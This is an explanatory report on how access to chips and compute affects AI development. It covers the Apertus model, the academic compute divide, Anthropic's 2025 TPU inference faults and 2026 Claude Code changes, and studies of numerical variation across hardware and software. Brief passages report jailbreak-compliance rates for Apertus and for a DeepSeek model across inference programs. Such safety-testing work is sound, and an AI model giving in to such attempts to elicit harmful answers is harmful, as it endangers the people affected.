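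One likely cause is that the team had little time for trials at full scale. Developers normally end a training run by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. This usually improves a model noticeably, and it did for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, but it hardly helped the larger one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they had set the larger model's learning rate too low from the start. They write that the tight schedule left no time to work out proper rules for the rate or to try more values at scale. They tested individual design changes on models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 1/7,500 of the compute for the full run.

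The team also considered the two methods that had saved DeepSeek the most computing. It did not use a mixture of experts because it had not tested the design enough before training began. Late in the run it switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which raised the speed by about 26%. About 300 billion tokens later the loss rose sharply, so the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued in 16 bits. DeepSeek had made 8-bit training work for V3 with its own scaling method. Apertus therefore seems to have been limited more by time and experience than by chips, although more chips would have allowed more trials in the same months.

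Hardware may limit the next version more directly. According to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, project co-lead Imanol Schlag told an audience in Zurich that Apertus 2.0 will be the largest model the partners can train on their own infrastructure. Training has begun on thousands of GPUs, and the release is due in 2027.

The Swiss team behind Apertus is short of chips, and it also lacks the millions of user conversations that big companies learn from. Since September 2026 the Swiss company Proton has offered Apertus in its assistant Lumo and passed on feedback from users who volunteer it, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

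### What the owners chose

The most unusual features of Apertus have little to do with the number of chips. Its training text covers 1,811 languages, but in their natural proportions, so most of them make up very little of it.

The Apertus team also respected site owners' objections more strictly than most developers do. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs, including those that collect text for AI, to keep out. Developers who obey these files usually check them only when they collect a page. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the January 2025 files of up to two million of the largest sites. If a site blocked AI programs by then, they removed its pages from all their data back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. They kept pages from sites that had no such file.

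The Apertus team used Goldfish loss to keep the model from reciting its training text. The model reads every token but isn't trained to predict about 2% of them. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether it is left out, so a passage that appears many times has the same gaps each time, and the model never learns to continue it word for word.

The partners published Apertus's parameters, including intermediate versions saved during training, along with the training code, the tests and the programs that rebuild the training data. Commercial developers of open-weight models usually publish the parameters and say little about the data.

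A company with the same chips could have done all this, so these features reflect what the owners wanted, which was a model that complies with European law and that the public can inspect. Schlag also says that access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed. Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls.

Yet public money doesn't always lead to openness. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which released the parameters of Falcon 180B but only part of its training data. OLMo 2 is fully open, though a private non-profit developed it. A developer's purpose predicts openness better than who owns the machine. Terms of access still matter, because a commercial owner could have refused to let developers use its chips for a model that anyone can copy.

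Some of the model's behaviour also follows from the owners' choices. The team wrote a charter of 11 principles for answering controversial questions and used a survey to check whether people approved of them. It then trained Apertus to give answers that fit the charter. The project still relied on companies, although its chips were publicly owned. The team scored the answers with Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used a tool from the French company Mistral to divide text into tokens, and based its training code on Nvidia's.

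The team made no special effort to train Apertus to resist users who try to trick it into harmful answers. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove such training, so the researchers left this protection to whoever offers the model to the public. Apertus 70B complied with 31.9% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 38.8% for Llama 3.3 and 10.6% for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 is also open-weight, so releasing the weights did not require the team to leave this training out.

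### Four GPUs at a time

Very few academics have access to anything like Alps. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey had only 50 respondents, so the figures are uncertain, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. At the speed reached on Alps, four GPUs would take about 170 years to train Apertus 70B. They could repeat one of the small design trials in just over a week.

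Concern about this gap predates chatbots. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, the year of AlexNet, large companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their share of papers at the main AI conferences. Based on an analysis of the papers' text, they attributed the divergence between large companies and lower-ranked universities to access to computing power, which they called the "compute divide". Companies were also hiring professors in those years, which would have widened the gap too.

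In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues sorted notable models by training compute and by whether their developers came from universities, companies or both. They also tracked who built the most compute-intensive models of each period, comparing each model with others of its time to account for the general growth in compute. Academic-only teams became rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, the large general models that others adapt. Besiroglu and colleagues say this change coincided with the compute divide, which is a weaker claim than saying the divide caused it.

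Companies produced almost 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none that came from academia, according to Allen and Taufer. A university consortium has since trained a large model, Apertus, but it needed a national supercomputer for months to do so.

### What company co-authors add

Much academic AI research now consists of using models that companies have built. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) covers 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite at least one of 590 models. A language model classified each paper by whether it only mentions a model, uses one unchanged, or extends one by training it further or building on it. The share that extended a model fell from 17.0% in 2018–2022 to 14.9% in 2023–2025, while the share that used one unchanged rose from 17.8% to 21.4%.

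Papers with an industry co-author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to extend a model, a substantial difference given that only 13.3% of papers with no industry co-author and no identified funding did so. The difference stayed the same when Trišović and Sivaloganathan added what they call a compute control. They infer that company researchers bring something besides money and hardware, such as practical engineering knowledge.

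But the study controls for the number of parameters in the model that a paper cites, which is a poor guide to how many chips the researchers had. A professor with four GPUs and a company team with 4,000 could be working on the same 8-billion-parameter model. So the result is compatible with companies mainly contributing compute. Company researchers may also join projects that were going to extend a model anyway, as the study acknowledges. Outside computer science, the difference is 2.0 points and could be due to chance.

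The study also compares researchers by how they got their computing power. Those who received credits from a cloud or AI company were 3.8 points less likely to work with open-weight models and no more likely to extend a model. Those with donated hardware or time on a supercomputer were 1.1 points more likely to do each. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest this is because credits work only on one company's platform, while a researcher can run any downloadable model on a donated GPU. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and the 3.8-point gap shrinks to 1.1 points and loses statistical significance among papers whose authors' countries are known.

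### How public programmes share out machine time

Public programmes usually grant a number of hours on a machine for a stated project. In the United States, the ACCESS programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF) approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, combines time on public supercomputers with credits and other contributions from companies. It supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

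Open applications for computing time don't lead to equal use. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the national machines between 2014 and 2023. Their article is an opinion piece, but the reason they give is plausible. A large application takes weeks of work and technical staff, and the universities with the fewest GPUs also tend to have the least time and staff.

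The European Union's AI factories are support centres built around public supercomputers and meant for companies as well as researchers. Start-ups can apply for three sizes of computing grant. The smallest is about 5,000 GPU-hours, the middle one goes up to 50,000, and larger projects need a fuller review. Even 50,000 GPU-hours is less than 1% of what the main training run of Apertus 70B took, but it is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one.

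Colossus 1, a single commercial site, is much bigger than any of these machines, with about 20 times as many GPUs as Alps. JUPITER in Germany, the largest of the European public machines, has about 24,000 of the same chips as Alps, which is about a ninth as many GPUs as Colossus 1. AI researchers also have to share the public machines with other scientists. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent NAIRR, which is less than Anthropic pays in rent for the Colossus sites each day.

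### What outsiders can't examine

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that researchers without industrial computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier models. His article is a review and has no data of its own on this point. How much compute outside researchers need depends on the question they are studying.

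A researcher can test how a closed model answers by paying for queries, without needing any chips. To find out why it answers that way, the researcher needs the model's parameters, which only the company can provide, so more GPUs would not help.

Chips are often the obstacle to working with open-weight models. Apertus 70B fits on two H100s. V4-Pro would take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so an academic with four H100s can't load it, let alone train it further. Safety researchers can therefore examine the internals of a small open model but may not know whether their findings hold for the largest ones.

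Questions about the effects of training data are the most expensive to study, because the researcher has to control the training itself. Hernández-Cano and colleagues were able to do this with Apertus, planting passages from old books in its training data between one and 128 times each. An outsider could not have done the same with a closed model. They later gave the finished Apertus model the beginning of each passage. On average, its continuations were no closer to the original than for books outside the training data. Of the 10,672 planted passages, it largely reproduced 22, all from famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. These texts also appear across the web with different line breaks, which change the tokens that the Goldfish method skips.

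Even this experiment lacks a full control. To measure exactly how much the method helped at this size, the team would have to train a second 70-billion-parameter model without it, which would take another 6 million GPU-hours. Companies can run such comparisons more easily, if they give their safety teams the chips. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, which would have been nearly twice as many GPUs as Alps has.

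### Does scarcity lead to better research?

Allen and Taufer point out that academics have often responded to a shortage of computing power with new ideas that others later scaled up. AlexNet came from a university laboratory with two gaming cards, and Gu and Dao worked at universities when they designed Mamba. A researcher with four GPUs has good reason to look for methods that need less memory or fewer tokens. Anyone can use these methods, including people who want to run a model on a laptop.

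The Apertus project partly supports this view. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, its new training recipe needed 30–40% fewer tokens than a standard one to reach the same loss. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus Mini, 16 small models that demonstrate distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and quantization (storing parameters with fewer bits).

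But someone still has to train the large model that a small one learns from. If Gundlach and colleagues' findings still hold, academics who can only test small models may also miss the ideas that matter most at scale. Work on efficiency also does not replace outside examination of frontier models, since a researcher who makes a small model cheaper to run learns little about whether a large closed one is safe.

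## Claude on three kinds of chip: faults that changed its answers

Chips can affect a model's answers even after training. In August and September 2025, three faults in the way Anthropic ran its Claude models made some of their answers worse. Two of the faults arose on Google's TPUs.

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this gives it the capacity and geographic reach to serve users worldwide. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so Anthropic has to maintain a separate implementation of Claude for each. It aims for answers of the same quality on all three, so it has to check every infrastructure change on each platform.

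InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether this flexibility was worth the harm to development speed and customers. But Anthropic got roughly half of its capacity from Trainium alone, so it would probably have had to turn customers away if it had given up a platform.

### Three overlapping faults

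| Fault | Where it arose | Models and dates in 2025 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | The system that assigns requests to servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Return to the old settings on 2 September |
| Faulty search for likely tokens | The compiler for TPUs | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3, until 12 September, and some Sonnet 4 requests | Return to the old code, then a different search method |

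The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4 take in texts of up to a million tokens. The error had nothing to do with the properties of any chip. Anthropic says the misrouted requests got worse answers but does not explain why.

At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to the balance of traffic on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The error was much rarer on cloud companies' services, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and under 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The fix did not reach all of these services until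 18 September.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service. A feature meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic doesn't identify the feature, so it is hard to judge whether a similar mistake could have happened on a GPU.

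### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third fault began with the repair of an older one. A language model calculates a probability for each token that could come next, and the program running it then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's program considers only the most likely tokens, including enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program should always pick the most likely token. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU version sometimes dropped that token, so the company added a workaround.

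The cause was a mixture of number formats. Claude's models calculated these probabilities in bf16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in fp32. Google's compiler XLA, which translates programs into instructions for the TPU, can by default save time by running some operations in fp32 even where the program specifies bf16. As a result, some operations used probabilities rounded to bf16 and others used the more precise fp32 values.

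Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4012 and token B has 0.4008. In fp32, A is more likely. In bf16, neighbouring numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4004, and an operation may choose B. A program that mixed the two formats could even drop A entirely. If it found the highest probability in fp32, 0.4012, and then kept only tokens whose bf16 probability was at least that high, it would exclude A because A's bf16 probability is 0.4004.

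Either format would have been adequate on its own. The program picks A if it uses fp32 throughout and may pick B instead if it uses bf16 throughout, but the difference hardly matters when A and B are almost equally likely.

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes another consequence of the same compiler policy at Google. A program rounded numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the results from the originals to find the rounding errors. XLA kept everything in 32 bits and skipped the rounding, so every error came out as zero. The fault disappeared when engineers split the calculation into parts to inspect it, because the TPU then stored the intermediate results as 16-bit numbers.

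### The compiler fault underneath

In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote its code for selecting tokens so that the formats would no longer conflict. It also removed the December workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding a second fault.

That fault was in an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly by allowing mistakes among the less likely ones. A bug in XLA sometimes made it return completely wrong results and drop the most likely token, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. Batch size is the number of requests a server processes together, so if it varied with traffic, one person's answer could have depended on how many other people were using Claude.

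Cano and colleagues found a different fault in XLA that shows how such a search can go wrong. To search a list of 1,024 numbers, the compiler assigned them in turn to 128 lanes of the chip, eight to a lane. Counting from zero, item 3 in lane 5 came from position 3 × 128 + 5 = 389 in the original list, but the faulty code calculated 3 + 5 × 8 = 43. In a language model, an error like this would attach the right probability to the wrong token.

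The fault in approximate top-k was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The results also changed depending on which operations ran before or after the search, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. XLA merges neighbouring operations to save time, so inspecting a calculation can change how the TPU carries it out, as in the rounding example. This probably explains some of the inconsistency.

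Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 it had only user reports consistent with the fault, and it never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but it restored the old code for both models as a precaution. It then switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some more operations to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Haiku 3.5's parameters and training data were the same before, during and after the fault, so they can't explain these mistakes. The explanation has to include the chip, the compiler and the batch size. Anthropic's test code for the fault gave correct results on ordinary processors.

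It is fair to call this a software fault, since the TPUs carried out the instructions they received. But those instructions came from the TPU version of XLA, a compiler that fits programs to the chip, and Claude's GPU and Trainium servers do not use that version. Anthropic was using TPUs partly to get enough capacity, so its need for chips indirectly helps explain the fault.

A company that uses only one kind of chip can have similar trouble. Cano and colleagues report that one XLA customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update, and that another's search system silently lost about 30% of its top results. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved faults in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running language models. All made answers worse without causing an error message. About 19% came from numerical precision, and another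 25% from routines that do the heavy calculations on the chip. The rest were in more general code.

One such fault in vLLM made Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 do nearly 30% worse on a test of common sense. The model added up the same food order to $29 in the reference software and $100 in vLLM. Developers spent months looking in the wrong places before they found the fault.

### Why the tests missed the faults

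Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed tests. Its engineers also try the model themselves and release changes to a small group first. These checks did not show the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not make the final answer wrong.

Benchmarks are also too noisy to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests and turned half of those answers from right to wrong, the score would fall by 0.4 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that scores around 80% can easily score 1.3 points higher or lower by chance. The routing error was even harder to catch because Anthropic was not running its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers used.

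Safety evaluations can also miss rare faults, because a model that passes on one kind of chip may run with different software on another. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that these faults made Claude more willing to help with dangerous requests.

Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not reported. In a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had resolved two faults. Three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

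The programmer Mike Hearn criticised Anthropic for relying on broad evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. The criticism is reasonable, but unit tests would not have been enough. In *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*, Roune, who led software development for an earlier generation of TPU, considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any AI compiler. The suite has nearly 200,000 test cases, yet Google's engineers have since fixed more than 142 further faults in the TPU compiler, most of which gave wrong numbers without warning. There are too many possible combinations of operations, sizes and settings to test them all.

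Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters.

### Did a shortage of chips lower the quality?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was giving them worse answers to save computing capacity. Anthropic denied it in its September report: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In its earlier notice of 9 September, Anthropic had denied only that it reduced quality intentionally.

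The suspicion of rationing was understandable, because Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged that the company had also had capacity problems through much of July and August. No outsider has checked Anthropic's account, but it fits the symptoms better than rationing does, since saving computing capacity would not explain Thai words in an English answer.

The suspicion returned in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed over 6,800 coding sessions and concluded that the tool could not be trusted with complex engineering, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that some users thought Anthropic was trying to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems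 and promises stricter quality controls* notes that OpenAI had faced similar accusations about GPT-4 in 2023.

In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) blamed three changes to its products:

- On 4 March it lowered the default setting for how much Claude reasons before answering, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began deleting Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug repeated it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
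- On 16 April it instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and generally no more than 100 in a final answer. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Hardware was not among the causes. Anthropic said the fault lay in Claude Code and related products, and the systems that run the models were working normally. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before the first of these changes, so the changes may not explain every complaint. She linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users, but Anthropic replied that the update changed only the display.

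A shortage of chips could still have influenced these decisions. All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic admitted to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours. Anthropic was also rationing Claude at the time. Its own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, so it knowingly made the default answers a little worse, even if the model itself stayed the same.

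There is no direct evidence that a lack of chips was the reason. Anthropic says it lowered the effort because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen, which could happen even with plenty of chips. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning increased the load, because the servers had to reprocess text they could otherwise have reused.

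## Experiments that run the same model on different hardware

Anthropic's engineers could repair the faults of 2025, but chips that work correctly can also give different answers from the same parameters, because they round numbers and add them in different orders. Researchers have measured this by running or training the same model on different GPUs. Most of the large differences they found came from number formats and software, while changing only the GPU usually had little effect on test scores.

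### Why correct chips disagree

Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. A computer therefore can't store −99,999,999 exactly and rounds it to −100,000,000. The order of the additions then determines the result:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

Both calculations follow the rules of 32-bit arithmetic. A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it passes to the next layer. The chip splits each sum among many arithmetic units, then combines the subtotals. How it splits the sum depends on the chip's design, the software, the number of GPUs sharing the model and the number of requests in the batch.

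The differences are tiny and usually harmless, because the most likely token tends to lead by a wide margin. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model running at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so it wrote "have". From that word on, the two runs were continuing different texts, and they could use different methods and reach different conclusions.

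Rounding is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If it changed one token in 10,000 on average, about 3% of 300-token answers would contain a change, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. Reasoning models are the most likely to be affected because they produce long working.

Rounding also affects the output when the model picks tokens at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

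### Training the same network on four GPUs

In *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2024), Nelaturu, Ravichandran, Hooker and colleagues trained the same image classifiers on four Nvidia GPUs, the T4, V100, A100 and L4. They kept the random starting values, the order of the images and the software versions the same. For each group of images, they measured the largest change in loss when they replaced one GPU with another.

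| Pictures | Larger group | Change in loss | Smaller group | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sorted by ethnicity | White | 0.034 | Others | 0.122 |
| Faces, sorted by sex and hair colour | Women without blond hair | 0.025 | Blond men | 0.23 |
| Objects | Ships, all pictures | 0.017 | Ships, a fifth of the pictures | 0.046 |

The ships are the most informative case because the researchers changed only how many pictures of ships the network saw, and the effect of the GPU nearly tripled. Blond men may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to their number.

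They explain this with an approximation. If changing the GPU moves the trained parameters by a distance d, then, leaving out smaller terms,

change in a group's loss ≤ slope × d + ½ × curvature × d²

The slope measures how fast a group's loss changes as the parameters move, and the curvature measures how fast the slope changes. Training settles where the groups' slopes, weighted by size, cancel out. If one group has 90% of the pictures and another has 10%, the smaller group's slope must be nine times as steep, so the same small shift can affect it much more.

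This formula isn't specific to chips. A different random starting point would also change the parameters, and would presumably still affect the smaller group most. The experiment is good evidence that changing the GPU can disturb training and that the disturbance affects some groups more than others, but it gives little reason to think that any particular GPU is worse for minorities.

The effects on accuracy were modest, and Nelaturu and colleagues could reduce them. They measured how much each group's accuracy depended on the GPU and took the largest gap between two groups. For the unbalanced set of objects, this gap fell from 1.91 to 0.77 percentage points when they added a training penalty that made the network about equally certain about every group.

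These networks were small by today's standards, although the effect grew with their complexity. Repeating the experiment on a large language model would require a full training run on each kind of chip, so researchers working with language models have mostly studied inference and the shorter stages of training that follow the main run.

### Running the same model on different GPUs

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. They ran each model at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU (the L40S and the A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated these runs in three number formats. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

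| Model and test | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 30 contest problems | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 500 mathematics problems | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 30 contest problems | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 30 contest problems | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 30 contest problems | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

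The paper's headline figure of "up to 9% variation in accuracy" is the 9.15 in the first row, which is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. But each contest problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the longer test, the same model varied by only about one point. The length of its answers to the contest problems also varied. The standard deviation for the same question averaged about 9,200 tokens in bf16 and zero in fp32.

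The 9.15 figure combines the effects of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, so it doesn't isolate the effect of GPU type. In a separate comparison, token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S under the same conditions. They also tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. Nearly all the differences in accuracy disappeared when the same GPUs used 32-bit arithmetic, which is strong evidence that rounding caused them.

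Rounding made single runs unreliable but did not clearly favour one set-up. The researchers also let the models choose tokens at random and averaged many attempts at each contest problem. For the model in the first row, the standard deviation across GPU counts and batch sizes in bf16 was 1.7 points with 16 attempts and 0.4 with 64. In fp32 it was 0.7 with 64 attempts, so at that number of attempts most of the variation probably came from the random choices. The study covers only Nvidia GPUs and no very large models.

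### The software matters more

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the hardware the same and changed the inference software. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on one H100, one request at a time, in fp16 and at temperature zero. They compared five popular inference programs with a reference program, transformers. They then repeated one test, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, with two of the models on an Nvidia L40. The table shows the percentage of problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered correctly.

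| Program | H100 | L40 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 78.01 | −0.46 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 | 0.00 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 | −0.23 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 | −0.16 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 | +0.68 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 | +0.22 |

Changing the GPU moved the score by less than one point, compared with up to 16.6 points for changing the program on the H100. The GPU comparison is the best controlled comparison of chips among these experiments, because the program, number format, batch size and number of GPUs stayed the same. However, it covers only two Nvidia GPUs, and individual answers can change even when the total score does not.

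Most of the 16.6 points had nothing to do with arithmetic. By default, Ollama makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which is a bad idea in mathematics, where the working keeps repeating the same numbers. Turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also put an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. (The two corrections presumably overlap.)

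Real numerical differences between programs remained, and they could change scores on small tests by several points. For example, when two tokens have the same score, transformers picks the one with the lower number in its vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever the GPU finishes first. Making LMDeploy follow the same rule as transformers lowered the DeepSeek model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.5 points, or seven questions. Pape and colleagues found no numerical shortcut that consistently raised or lowered scores.

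The share of attempts that tricked the DeepSeek model into harmful answers also differed by 8.9 percentage points between programs. With Llama 3.1 8B, such attempts rarely worked in any of the programs. The results of a safety test on an open-weight model may therefore not hold for someone who runs the same parameters with different software.

These results help assess a claim about GLM-4.6, an older open-weight model from Z.ai. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) cite an Epoch AI test in which the model's accuracy on difficult science questions ranged from roughly 0% to 85%, depending on which company ran it. They attribute the gap to the companies' set-ups, "the underlying hardware included".

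In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI identifies bugs and instabilities at the companies that run the models as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. It does not single out hardware. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the test covered 15 of these companies. The questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. A score near 0% suggests failed requests or answers that were cut off, which rounding can't explain. Some of the companies may have used different chips, but the test can't show how much that mattered.

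### When training and inference round differently

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. An inference program writes the answers, a grader scores them, and a training program makes the tokens in good answers more likely. Both programs use the same parameters but round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same answer. The training program then learns from answers that, by its own calculation, the model would have written more or less often. One correction multiplies each answer's influence by a weight:

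weight = probability in the training program / probability in the inference program

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the training program made every token 0.1% more likely, the weight of a 5,000-token answer would be 1.001⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 148. In practice the differences partly cancel, but the weights for long answers still vary so widely that they slow training.

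In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the bf16 format, which rounds eight times as coarsely as fp16. They found that switching to fp16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller. For their main test, they selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved in 20–80% of attempts, so that a good training method should raise its accuracy on them to nearly 100%.

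In bf16, a standard method peaked at 73% with one software framework and 84% with another, then got worse. The best correction in bf16 reached 95%. Switching to fp16 gave 99%, and it also gave 39% instead of 34% on a separate mathematics contest. All these runs used eight A100s, so the chip can't explain the difference.

Hardware still influenced the choice of format. Google's TPUs and later Nvidia's GPUs supported bf16, whose wide range let developers skip the extra steps that fp16 needs to keep small numbers from rounding to zero. According to Qi and colleagues, bf16 therefore became the standard format for the main training run. Developers then kept using it for reinforcement learning, where precision matters more than range.

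In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), researchers built an inference program that matched the training program bit for bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with this program and with vLLM, an ordinary inference program. With vLLM, the average reward on training problems rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. With the matching program, it kept rising and reached 0.753. The mismatch was the only difference between the runs, so small rounding differences were enough to ruin the training.

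Researchers disagree about whether number formats fully explain the mismatch. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), its size depends on the parameter values reached during training, and smaller adjustments can suppress it. More precision doesn't always solve the problem either. *Defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in TRL* describes a simple test in which a small model failed to learn with the software's default 32-bit setting.

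There is weak evidence that the GPU matters here as well. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance, had four training runs collapse on a cluster of Nvidia L20 GPUs, and traced the problem to a mismatch between fast inference programs and the training software. *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a set of notes on the problem, gives typical sizes of the mismatch as 0.0005–0.001 on the H20, 0.001–0.01 on the L20 and 0.01–1 on the A100. If these figures are right, the same code could train well on one GPU and fail on another. But the figures are second-hand, and inference programs often use different routines on different GPUs, so software may account for much of the difference.

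### Making inference repeatable

Software can remove many of these differences by always adding numbers in the same order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, identified changing batch sizes as the main reason that people get different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Inference programs normally split a sum in whichever way is fastest for the number of requests in the batch. A deterministic program uses the same split for every batch, so other people's requests no longer affect the answer. It is somewhat slower, because the fixed split is often not the fastest.

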